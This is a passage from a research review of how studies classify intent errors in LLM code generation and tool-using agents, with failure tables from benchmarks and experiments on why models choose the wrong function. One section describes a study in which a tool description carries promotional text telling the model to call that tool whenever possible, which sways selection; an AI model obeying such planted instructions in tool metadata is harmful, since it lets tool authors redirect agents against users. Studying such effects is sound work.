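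Tufano and colleagues could identify a reason as well as a type for 186 of the problems. The most common reason was incomplete requirements, with 43 cases. Ambiguity caused another 24, bringing the two to 36% of the 186. The model had ignored instructions in 24 cases and hallucinated an API in 27. *Beyond Functional Correctness* attributes only 1.90% of its hallucinatory samples to ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. Its annotators worked with benchmark tasks, whose descriptions had been prepared for testing, and they blamed the model by default when they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt. The two percentages have different bases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmarks understate how often the request itself is the problem.

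### Errors that stop the program

The largest recent study, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), excludes programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, including those with intent errors, because classifying them requires a judgement about intended behaviour. It covers 86,726 programs that seven models wrote for programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched those of human annotators on 81–91% of a test sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

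With an ordinary prompt, mismatched types made up a third of the labelled compilation errors, and missing imports made up 30%. Another 6% were calls to undeclared functions, which the model may have invented or failed to define. A selection error would appear in these data only if it also caused a type mismatch or a crash, so the figures can't show whether intent errors are more common than other kinds.

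The same mistake can stop a program in one language and only produce a wrong result in another. If a calculation produces a number too large for its type, Rust stops the program in the tested set-up, while C, C++ and Java carry on with a wrong number. A wrong assumption about the input format often crashes a Java or Rust program but gives a wrong answer in C or C++. The data set labels the mistake if the program stops, but excludes the same mistake if the program only gives a wrong result.

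A compilation error can also hide another error. Nogueira and colleagues sent failed programs back to the models with the error. For calls to undeclared functions, the compilation error disappeared in 86% of cases, but only 7.9% of the programs then passed every test. Some of the programs that compiled but still failed may have been based on misreadings of the problem, which a count of first errors would have missed.

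### How the labels correspond

The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by their observable effects in an attempt to combine earlier taxonomies. It places "API knowledge conflict" among errors that occur when a program runs, and "requirement deviation" among programs that run but do the wrong thing. Sorting by effect is easier than judging what the model understood, but it splits selection errors between two categories, depending on whether calling the wrong function causes a crash.

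The table matches each scheme's labels to four kinds of fault, based on the published definitions and examples. The match is approximate where a definition is vague. A dash means the scheme has no label for that fault.

| Scheme | Real function, wrong for the task | Invented function or parameter | Right function, wrong argument value | Other departure from the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFeedback | E2.1, misread intent | E2.3 for functions, E3 for parameters | E4 | – |
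| Zhuo and colleagues | Intent misuse | Hallucination | Unclear; hallucination if the value is made up | – |
| Liu and colleagues, *Beyond Functional Correctness* | Behaviour conflict or library/project knowledge | Library/project knowledge | Behaviour or data conflict | Behaviour conflict, unless the program is merely incomplete |
| Zhang and colleagues | API knowledge conflict; requirement violation if the function is unsafe | API knowledge conflict, or dependency conflict within a project | API knowledge conflict | Functional requirement violation |
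| Wang and colleagues | Wrong method/variable | Undefined name | Constant value error, among others | Wrong logical direction, missing steps |
| Lee and colleagues | Requirement deviation if it runs, API knowledge conflict if it crashes | Invalid reference or API knowledge conflict | Incorrect logical flow if it runs, API knowledge conflict if it crashes | Requirement deviation |
| Tufano and colleagues | Wrong API used | Non-existing function/attribute | Wrong parameters | Incorrect algorithm, incomplete feature |
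| Nogueira and colleagues | Only if compilation fails or the program crashes | Undeclared function, no attribute | Only if compilation fails or the program crashes | Only if compilation fails or the program crashes |

The call to `np.abs` would fall in the first column of faults throughout. Zhuo and colleagues count it as a failure of intent, while Zhang and colleagues would count it as missing knowledge. Wang and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues would record a wrong function without specifying the cause. Nogueira and colleagues would miss it if the program ran to the end. Only the AutoFeedback rule would classify the wrong name directly as a misreading of the user's intent, although no user gave an instruction in this case.

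## How studies of tool-using agents classify intent errors

An agent can make dozens of calls and several mistakes in one task, so annotators have to decide which mistake made the task fail before they can say whether the cause was a misread request. When people labelled failed customer-service runs, missing information was the most common cause and misread intent came fourth. In a much larger set of failures that a model labelled, misunderstanding the task came second overall and first for six of the 20 models tested.

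### Choosing the decisive mistake

For *AGENTRX* (2026), Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft annotated 170 failed runs. A run is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its messages, its calls and the results it received. The annotators first marked every mistake in a run, including those the agent later corrected. They then identified the "critical failure", the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover, and gave it a single category.

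In one run, a team of agents needed information from a PDF. The web-browsing agent could not download the file, so the coordinating agent gave the job to a file-handling agent. That agent saved the PDF but then tried to open it at a path that did not exist. An earlier dataset, Who&When, lists the web-browsing agent as the cause of the failure. Barke and colleagues blame the file-handling agent, because the team had already found a way round the download problem. This changes the error's category in their scheme from a failure to follow instructions to invented information.

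Annotators often have to choose among several mistakes in the same run. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, they marked 295 mistakes, nearly seven per run, but each run contributed only one label to the ranking.

The rule also affects which kinds of error can rank high. An invalid call usually returns an error message, which gives the agent a chance to correct it. Suppose an agent handling the Friday request calls `cancel_event` with the made-up identifier `friday-3pm-dana`, gets an error, looks up the calendar and then cancels the 10 am meeting with Dana. The AutoFeedback analysis, which checked calls against a reference, would have counted the made-up identifier as an error, but under the critical-failure rule only the wrong cancellation counts. Barke and colleagues found one invalid call among their 170 critical failures, but the agents may have made other invalid calls and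 recovered from them.

### Misread intent in four settings

The runs came from four groups of tasks. τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark in which one model plays the customer and another plays the agent. GPT-4o attempted 115 of its retail tasks, such as returning an order or changing an address, and failed 39. Flash is a system of agents that follow a troubleshooting guide when a cloud service has an incident. Magentic-One handles open-ended web and file tasks. The remaining 45 runs came from two earlier collections and include software development and mathematics tasks.

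The table shows each category's percentage of the failed runs, in order of its share in τ-bench.

| Critical failure | τ-bench retail | Flash | Magentic-One | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified intent | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
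| Unsupported request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Invented or altered information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| System failure | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Invalid call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Blocked by a safety or access rule | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| Number of failed runs | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

"Intent–plan misalignment" is the category for misread intent. Its share ranges from 15.4% in τ-bench to zero in Flash, where the written guide probably leaves less room to misread the goal. Only 13 of the 170 runs fall into this category, compared with 52 in which an agent misread a tool's output. The τ-bench figure rests on just six runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 30%.

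Barke and colleagues also define intent–plan misalignment in two inconsistent ways. In their list of categories, the agent "misinterprets the user's goal or constraints" and therefore plans the wrong thing. In a later passage on how to tell the categories apart, the agent understands the intent correctly but forms the wrong plan. Only the first is a misreading of the user. The checklist for resolving unclear cases matches the first definition, but at least one annotated run fits the second better. In that run, the coordinating agent repeatedly tried to get information by email. The annotators called this a poor strategy and recorded it as intent–plan misalignment, although an agent can choose a poor strategy for a goal it has understood. The category may therefore overstate how often agents misread the user.

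Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89. But a sample of 30 would contain only two or three cases of intent–plan misalignment on average, so this agreement is weak evidence that people can recognise that category reliably.

### Counting missing information as misread intent

Misread intent can appear to be either the main problem in the 39 τ-bench runs or a fairly minor one, depending on whether it is grouped with underspecified intent. When the two are counted separately, underspecified intent is the largest category, at 33.3% of the failures, and misread intent ranks fourth. Together they account for 48.7%, more than twice the share of any other category.

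Acting on an incomplete request can reasonably be classified either as misreading intent or as a separate kind of error. An agent cannot work out a delivery address that the customer never gave, so guessing one differs from misreading a clear instruction. Yet the agent usually shares the blame. Under the checklist, annotators assign a run to underspecified intent if the agent went ahead without the missing information or did not ask for it when it should have. In τ-bench, the agent could have asked the simulated customer. If the agent guesses an address and the shop accepts it, the result is an intent error as defined here, whichever category the annotators choose.

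Merging matters less in Flash, where the combined share is 19.0%, still behind misread tool output and failures to follow instructions. The annotators found no underspecified requests in the other two groups, so merging changes nothing there.

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that largely merges the two. It sorts the failures of four open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, into policy violations, wrong retrieval from tool outputs, incomplete work, and "contextual misinterpretation and hallucination". The last category covers agents that infer the wrong intent from subtle or ambiguous instructions. In the paper's example, a customer implies that they want to exchange an item, but the agent processes a return. Both functions exist, and the context was enough to identify the right one, so this is a selection error that probably does come from misread intent.

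This category is broader than E2.1, AutoFeedback's category for calls to the wrong documented function. It also applies when the agent picks the right function but acts on the wrong order or misapplies a condition that the user set. Cancelling the 10 am meeting with Dana would count as misinterpretation. However, the label also covers hallucination, so its total does not isolate misread intent.

Saeidi and colleagues found that contextual misinterpretation and policy violations were the two main causes of failure on τ-bench. When they tested the same models on telecom and telehealth tasks from a related benchmark, incomplete work became the leading cause. They show the shares only in charts, but the change in order is further evidence that a ranking of these causes from one setting may not hold in another.

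### Misunderstood tasks in MCP-Atlas

People can annotate only so many long runs, so larger studies use a model instead. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same 1,000 tasks, using 36 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Each task offered the model 6 to 37 functions but required only 2 to 8, and the request never named them. A judge model compared the final answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. If the answer scored below 75%, a judge model examined the run and picked the main cause of failure from 11 categories.

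Here are the results for about 6,900 failures, as percentages:

| Main cause | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 18.7 | Stopped before finishing all the steps |
| Task misunderstanding | 15.1 | Answered a different question or missed a key requirement |
| Faulty synthesis | 12.0 | Combined correct results wrongly |
| No tool use | 10.5 | Answered from memory |
| Failed error recovery | 10.3 | Repeated a failing call or gave up |
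| Wrong tool | 9.0 | Chose a function that could not supply the information |
| Misread response | 7.6 | Took the wrong field or row from a result |
| Malformed call | 6.9 | Right function, wrong parameters |
| Hallucinated fact | 4.1 | Stated something that no result contained |
| Logical error | 4.1 | Reasoned wrongly from correct data |
| Constraint violation | 1.7 | Ignored an explicit condition |

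Unlike AutoFeedback, this scheme separates errors in choosing a function from errors in understanding the task. Searching Wikipedia for a figure held only in the company's database is a wrong choice of tool. If the user asked for average revenue in December and the model reports total revenue for the year, the error is in understanding the task, even if the model called the right function. The AutoFeedback rule would classify the Wikipedia search as misread intent and could miss the revenue mistake, which may not involve a wrong function name.

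Other boundaries are less clear. "Malformed call" includes wrong values as well as missing arguments and wrong types, so some of these calls are valid in the sense used here, and some may be intent errors. "Task misunderstanding" also overlaps with "constraint violation", since an ignored condition can be a key requirement. Together these two categories make up 16.8%, still less than early termination.

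One published task shows how hard it can be to choose a single cause for a failure. The user asks for the date and locality of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for first, and the expected answer lists all of them. A model that reports only one fails, because it scores at most 70% even with half credit for each fact about the campaigns. The judge could say that the model misread the data, stopped too early or missed a requirement. The user's wording suggests only one campaign, so some people would hardly call the answer a misunderstanding.

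MCP-Atlas also could not reproduce the leading category from τ-bench. Bandi and colleagues told the task writers to avoid ambiguity, and each task is a single message with no simulated user to answer questions. The classification scheme has no category for missing information. MCP-Atlas also scores only the final answer, so an unwanted change to a file or record would go unnoticed if the answer was still right.

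### How the ranking changes between models

The overall figures don't show the large differences between models. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each model failed, followed by selected causes as percentages of those failures.

| Model | Tasks failed | Task misunderstanding | Early termination | Faulty synthesis | No tool use | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 55.5 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 6.6 |
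| GPT-5.1 | 49.9 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 7.9 | 22.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4 | 15.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 14.0 | 36.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.8 | 13.7 | 42.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 3.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.4 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark | 17.8 | 17.2 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 8.9 |

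Task misunderstanding was the largest category for GPT-5.5, at 23.4%. It also led for Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2.5, though for three of these its lead was under half a percentage point. Early termination led for eight models, and other causes led for the remaining six.

Misread intent can account for a larger share of a model's failures even if the model misunderstands no more tasks. GPT-5.1 misunderstood about 6.0% of all 1,000 tasks (12.0% of the 49.9% it failed), and GPT-5.5 misunderstood about 5.8%. The share of failures caused by misread intent nearly doubled because GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes of other kinds. For instance, failures from not using any tool fell from about 11% of tasks to 3%. If this pattern continues, misread intent could become the leading cause of failure because other errors decline faster.

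Early termination can also hide misunderstandings, because an agent that stops halfway may never reach the step it would get wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 appears to misunderstand slightly more tasks than GPT-5.4 (5.8% against 4.4%).

Between those two models, the share of wrong-tool failures fell from 10.0% to 4.0% while task misunderstanding rose from 15.0% to 23.4%. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, wrong-tool failures fell from 11.7% to 1.7%, and task misunderstanding hardly changed. If models chose the wrong tool mostly because they misread requests, the two categories should tend to fall together. These results are evidence against using the number of wrong-tool failures to estimate how often models misread the user.

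The labelling may have differed between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 come from three different companies but have very similar profiles, with under 4% early termination, few wrong tools and many synthesis errors. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all have about 40% early termination. Bandi and colleagues interpret this as a real change, with newer agents persisting with a task but then misusing the evidence they collect. A change in the judge model or its instructions between rounds of labelling could produce the same pattern. The results date from May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed again.

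### Schemes with no category for intent

Some researchers classify errors only by what the agent did. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors on 150 requests into seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, bad formatting, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and wrong argument values. A program can detect most of these by comparing the output with the schemas and the reference calls.

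This scheme records intent errors under other names. In one case, a user asked for jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 requested jokes about the workplace. The call was valid, and Kokane and colleagues recorded the error as a wrong argument value. Calls to real but wrong functions are harder to find. The category for wrong function names covers only invented names, so when a model picks a similar existing function, the error is counted as too few calls because the required call is missing. This was the most common type of error, but it also includes cases where a model answered only the first of several questions, so the total doesn't show how often models chose the wrong function. The models are also old, and GPT-4 was the most successful of them.

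*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) mainly examines whether models use the results they receive. In 750 tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model was likely to remember. Another 250 tasks needed no tool. The failure labels cover skipped tools, ignored results, fabricated output and unnecessary calls, plus wrong direct answers on the tasks that needed no tool. Of the 19 models in the main comparison, all except Llama-3.1-8B skipped a needed tool more often than they ignored or fabricated a result.

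A model may skip a tool because it relies on its memory or because it misreads the question as needing no lookup, and both cases get the same label. Calling the wrong function also has no label of its own. It would probably count as an ignored result, because the answer would lack the expected value.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and groups more than sixty named error categories into six clusters. None of the clusters is specifically about misreading a clear request. The review contrasts Kokane and colleagues' categories, which describe faults in the output, with those of NoisyToolBench, which describe what the user's instruction left out. Neither kind of category identifies cases where a model misunderstood a complete request.

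Saeidi and colleagues publish a failed run that different studies would classify differently. A user asks the agent to message Frank, and the agent understands the request. The function also needs the sender's name, which the user has not given, so the agent enters "user". The service returns an error saying that the sender or receiver does not exist. The agent asks the user to confirm Frank's name but never asks for the sender's, and it keeps failing. Under Barke and colleagues' definitions, this is most likely an underspecified request. In MCP-Atlas, it could be a malformed call or failed error recovery, and Kokane and colleagues would record a wrong argument value. Saeidi and colleagues' own scheme could class it as a policy violation, the category in which they list made-up arguments.

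### How reliable a model's labels are

Annotating the 170 runs by hand took 62.5 hours, so Barke and colleagues built a program, AgentRx, to automate the work. It derives checks from the function schemas, any written policy and the earlier steps of the run. For example, if an agent says that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, the program can count the entries in the tool's response. AgentRx passes a log of failed checks to a judge model, GPT-5 in the main tests, which chooses the critical step and its category.

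GPT-5, as the judge, chose the same category as the human annotators in 46% to 66% of runs with the best set-up for each group of tasks. Results varied much more between individual categories in τ-bench. The judge identified 5.6% of intent–plan misalignment cases with the checklist alone and 61.1% with both the checklist and the log. It never identified underspecified intent, in 39 attempts with the log and 39 without. Human annotators assigned more failures to this category than to any other, so a ranking based on the judge's labels would have missed the most common cause of failure.

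The judge also makes some categories look more common than they are. Without the log, GPT-5 used "did not follow instructions or the plan" as a catch-all for failures with other causes. When Barke and colleagues ran the full program on 1,022 runs from another collection, this was again the most common label. They had no human labels for the critical failures in those runs, so they could not check how many of the program's labels were correct.

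Labels can differ even when they describe visible behaviour. Soni had a rule-based program and two judge models label every run, and used the majority label. Agreement among the three, measured by kappa, was 0.69 overall. It was 0.78 for skipped tools, which are easy to see in the record, but only 0.53 for ignored results, partly because kappa tends to be low for rare labels. For code that failed to compile or crashed, GPT-4.1-mini's labels usually matched those of human annotators, but error messages are much stronger evidence for a judge than a user's unstated purpose.

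Saeidi and colleagues checked their labels by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1-mini, which identified the same two leading problems. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one judge, but two models from the same company could make the same mistakes.

For MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues had three models score the answers, and each tested model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on which one did the scoring. They report no such comparison for the causes of failure. The judge that chose the causes was also given a reference solution, so its labels may be biased towards the route that the task's author took. Only 3.6 points separate early termination from task misunderstanding across all models, and task misunderstanding from faulty synthesis for GPT-5.5, so errors in the labels could easily reverse either order.

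## Why models pick the wrong function for a clear request

Researchers study why models choose the wrong function in two ways. Some read failed outputs and judge what went wrong. Others change one thing, such as a function's description or its place in the list, and see whether the model's choice changes. The idea that models misread the user rests mostly on annotators' judgements. Most of the experiments change only the functions, not the request, yet the models' choices often shift. At least some wrong choices therefore have little to do with how the model understood the user.

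In many of these experiments, though, any of the available functions could fulfill the request. These experiments measure the model's preference, which leads to an error only if it outweighs a real difference between the functions.

### Overlooked conditions

A model may follow the main part of a request and miss a condition attached to it. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for such mistakes in code by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Four reviewers compared programs that ran but gave the wrong output with correct versions. In one exercise, a function had to return false if a list contained more than one duplicate of the same number, so a number could appear twice but not three times. The generated program rejected any list in which a number appeared twice. Another exercise asked for the XOR of two strings of binary digits, which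 compares them digit by digit, but the program added them as numbers.

The reviewers proposed six reasons for the mistakes, such as a misleading signature (the line that gives a function's name and parameters). Chen and colleagues first inferred these reasons from finished code, which often fits several explanations, though they also report experiments to confirm them. For example, the model that added the two strings may have misread "XOR" or reproduced a more familiar exercise.

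A more direct test is to add a condition to the request and see whether the choice changes. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, did this with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They offered two email functions that were identical except that one had an optional `cc` field. When the request didn't mention a CC, the models chose the function with `cc` in 45–63% of trials and mostly took whichever function came first. When the request asked for a CC, all five models chose the function with `cc` in every valid trial, even when it came second. The request was short and had only one explicit condition, so the models might still miss one of several conditions in a longer request.

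### Similar functions and long lists

The more functions a model can choose from, the more of them are likely to resemble the right one. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses a test set of 100 functions with deliberate near misses, such as `create_event` for a task that requires updating an existing event, or the pair `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Researchers have to vary the number of near misses and the length of the list separately to find out whether near misses matter more.

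Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, changed the functions offered in 4,000 test tasks, which originally had about five each. They kept the functions that the reference calls needed and added others from a pool of 1,568. In one version they added random functions, and in the other, those whose names and descriptions were closest to the needed ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed successfully after training with their method.

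| Functions in the list | Random additions | Similar additions |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 (original) | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| 20 | 70.3 | 38.6 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 57.8 | 33.0 |
| 150 | 51.3 | 28.2 |

Success was lower with 20 mostly similar functions than with 150 mostly random ones. Prompt length can't explain this, because the similar lists of 20 took up about 3,700 tokens, while the random lists of 20 took up about 4,600. The figures for the longest lists are less reliable because Zhan and colleagues skipped tasks that didn't fit in the model's context window, including 89% of those with 150 functions and random additions.

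Some of the similar functions may also have been suitable. Zhan and colleagues describe no check for this, and they scored calls against the reference, so choosing an equivalent function counted as a failure. Equivalent functions are common in practice. Among 367,174 tools for the Model Context Protocol, Li, Qiao and Gao found 169 called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. The fall from 79.1% to 38.6% therefore probably overstates how many wrong choices the similar functions caused.

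Other results suggest that the similarity of the available functions matters more than their number. In *RS-Claw* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite images, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added functions from the same field, but not when they added unrelated ones. In *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 77% with lists of 50 to 300 synthetic functions. It failed completely once the list reached about 494 functions, because the schemas no longer fitted in its context window. *EarthVerse* (2026) found that agents scored 9.8 points lower with a full catalogue of 170 scientific tools than with six basic ones, though the score did not fall with every increase in catalogue size.

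Newer models may cope better with similar functions, but the evidence is weak. *ToolMATH* (2026) gave models mathematics problems with the functions they needed, then added five similar ones. Claude 4.6's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.8%, and GPT-5's stayed at 99.2%. But Claude also scored 97.8% when the needed functions were missing, and GPT-5 called a function on only about one problem in twenty. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models choose a function when they can't solve a problem without one.

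Models also fail for reasons other than choosing the wrong function. In one part of *Live API-Bench* (2025), each request needs only one function. Even with 90% of the other functions removed, the best GPT-4o agent completed only 71% of the tasks.

### Misleading names

A model sees a function's name, description and parameters, but not its code. Li, Qiao and Gao tested how much each part affects the model's choice. They gave models two to five functions that differed in only one part, and balanced the order in which the functions appeared. The models chose functions for five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, with 50 requests per task.

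Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email functions differed only in the name of the recipient field, the models chose the one with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in 1–10% of trials. They chose `receiver` over `to` in 35–51%, where 50% would mean no preference. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words. Li, Qiao and Gao suggest that `recipient_id` made the function seem to need an identifier, while the user had given an email address. The drop with `recipient_id` disappeared when both functions had the same description of the field.

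The models avoided `recipient_id` even when this meant choosing the wrong function. In the CC test, all five had always chosen the function with the `cc` field when the request called for it. When that function also used `recipient_id`, three of them chose it in only 53–67% of trials. In the rest, they chose a function with no field for the CC. These models had handled the same requests correctly before, so the errors came from the misleading name. In a log, these calls would look like a failure to notice the CC request, and the AutoFeedback rule would label them as misread intent.

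The way a user formats information also affects which function a model picks. For code repositories, the models usually preferred a function with separate fields for the owner and the repository name. When an equivalent request gave both as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, this preference was weaker in all five models, and Qwen3.7-Plus preferred the function with a single field. Li, Qiao and Gao turned off the models' reasoning where they could and minimized it for Gemini, so a model that reasons before it chooses might be less sensitive to such details.

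A good description can make up for an uninformative function name. *Live API-Bench* replaced function names with labels such as `func_17` and made the argument names equally uninformative. Where the functions had detailed descriptions, performance fell by only 3%. On two other sets of tasks, where the functions were more generic and their descriptions harder to interpret, performance fell to almost zero. The requests had not changed, so the models failed because they could no longer tell what the functions did.

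One test found little sign that training a model on particular function names makes it depend on them. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) renamed the function `search_map_coordinates` and compared a base model with versions trained further on tool use. The base model kept 82% of its original accuracy, while two of the trained versions kept 88% and 90% of theirs.

### Order, favourable descriptions and familiarity

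When functions are equally suitable, many models choose the first one listed. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical copies of the function needed for each of a set of BFCL tasks. GPT-4.1 called the first copy correctly in 80.2% of the tasks and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never called the second copy correctly. The five newer models that Li, Qiao and Gao tested showed a similar preference, choosing the first of two functions for placing an order in 92–100% of trials when the functions differed only in name.

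A description can also promote a function without adding information about what it does. Faghih and colleagues gave models a choice between a function and a copy of it. To the copy's description they added a sentence that called it the most effective function for the purpose and told the model to call it whenever possible. Across both orders of listing the two, GPT-4.1 correctly called the promoted copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When the added text said only that the function was "actively maintained", the figures were 79.7% and 18.6%.

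In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted real functions from different providers into ten groups of five interchangeable functions. They wrote 100 requests for each group and rotated the order of the functions so that each came first once per request. On average, 25% to 37% of a model's choices would have had to change for it to use all five functions equally often. Models relied more on order when they had no strong preference for a particular function.

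The best predictor of a function's popularity was how closely its description matched the requests. But this and six other features, such as the length of the description, together explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling the functions' descriptions changed the models' choices more than scrambling their names or parameter descriptions did. This does not necessarily conflict with the large effect of parameters in the 2026 experiment, because Li, Qiao and Gao changed the parameters' names and structure, while Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the parameter descriptions.

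Models might also prefer functions they have seen often in training. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text dominated by one function for identifying languages. The function's share of the model's choices within its group of five rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with most of the increase in the first third of the training. The increase shows that exposure can cause a preference, but the function remained below the 20% it would have received if the model had used all five equally.

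These preferences matter most when nothing else distinguishes the functions. In the CC test, order no longer affected any of the five models' choices once the request included a reason to choose the second function. In the calendar example, order would probably matter most if the developer had described both `cancel_event` and `decline_event` as "removes a meeting from the calendar".

### Outdated or missing knowledge

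A model can understand a request and still choose the wrong function because it doesn't know the API well enough. Library functions are a good test of this because developers often replace them after a model has been trained. SciPy, for example, removed its `histogram` function and told users to call NumPy's instead.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from four families, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, on 270 updates to Python libraries. Each prompt described an update and asked for an example that used the new or changed function, which left little room to misread the task. Given only the description, the models adopted the update at least partly in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those programs ran successfully. Adding the full documentation to the prompt raised the share that ran to 66.36%, so missing knowledge explains some of the failures.

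Outdated knowledge doesn't explain every wrong choice of function. Prompts that told the models to reason first or check their own code raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points, without giving the models any new facts about the function. When models failed to adopt an update, they used the old function in 16.4% of cases and left the update out in 42.1%. Many of the other errors would not be errors in choosing a function. Incorrect parameters, for example, made up 26.6% of the errors in programs that adopted the update but did not run. The models tested are also fairly old, and a program that runs may still do the wrong thing.

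Models aren't good at filling such gaps by experiment either. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) let models try inputs on Python functions whose code and names they couldn't see. The best model, Claude 4 Opus, described over 45% of the functions poorly. The strongest models failed mainly because they tried too few inputs or drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

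When a model calls a service, the prompt usually includes the function descriptions, so outdated memory should matter less. But the near-total failure with uninformative names and generic descriptions suggests that a vague description leaves a similar gap in what the model knows.

### Training to match one reference call

Developers often train models by rewarding calls that match a reference. Zhan and colleagues give an example in which this penalises a good answer. A user asks where an order is, and the reference call is `get_order_status`. The model calls `get_order_history`, finds the latest status there and correctly tells the user that the order is out for delivery. The call still receives a negative reward. After many such cases, a model might learn which functions the annotators usually chose instead of which functions meet the user's need.

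The available comparison doesn't support the idea that rewarding models for matching a reference leads them to choose wrong functions, though the idea is plausible. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with rewards for matching the reference and once with rewards from a judge model that decided only whether the task was solved. The reference-trained model scored 69.8% on BFCL, against 67.6% for the judge-trained model, and completed 41.0% of the tasks on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, against 30.2%. The two rewards also differed in how much the model could learn from each attempt, because only the reference reward gave partial credit. Zhan and colleagues didn't count how often each version chose a wrong function, so the effect of reference matching on selection errors remains untested.

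### What a model's internal state shows

If a model understands a request but calls the wrong function, its internal state might still contain the right choice. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, examined the hidden state, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each function, they averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that should lead to it into a "tool vector". They then predicted the function for a new request by finding the tool vector closest to its hidden state.

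The researchers could also switch a model's choice from one function to another by adding the difference between the two tool vectors to the model's hidden state just before it wrote the call. On a list of 15 functions, this steering made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters name the target function in 56–78% of the pairs tested, compared with at most 1% without it. In the middle layers of three models, steering worked better than raising the score of the target's name, which suggests that the choice begins to form before the model is ready to write the name. However, most of the targets didn't suit the requests, so the experiment shows that researchers can cause a wrong choice but doesn't explain how wrong choices normally arise.

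A model may decide whether to call a function separately from choosing which one to call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identified an internal signal for the decision to call that works across different functions. Unnecessary calls and wrong function choices could therefore have different causes.

Being able to read the right function from the hidden state doesn't prove the model had settled on it. Wu and colleagues found that a separate program that saw only the request could identify the right function about as well, so the hidden state may just reflect the request's topic. They also shuffled the list of functions and looked at cases where this changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state matched the model's answer for the same order 172 times and its answer for the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, each count was 76, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference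 was too small to pass the test.

Wu and colleagues also tried to use tool vectors to correct errors on BFCL. For the calls where the two closest vectors were hardest to tell apart, they replaced the model's choice with the function whose vector was closest. This lowered accuracy for every model tested. Accuracy should have risen if the models had often represented the right choice in a form that this method could read. However, each model made only 10 to 19 errors in the main error analysis, so the method had few errors to fix and could turn many correct calls into wrong ones.

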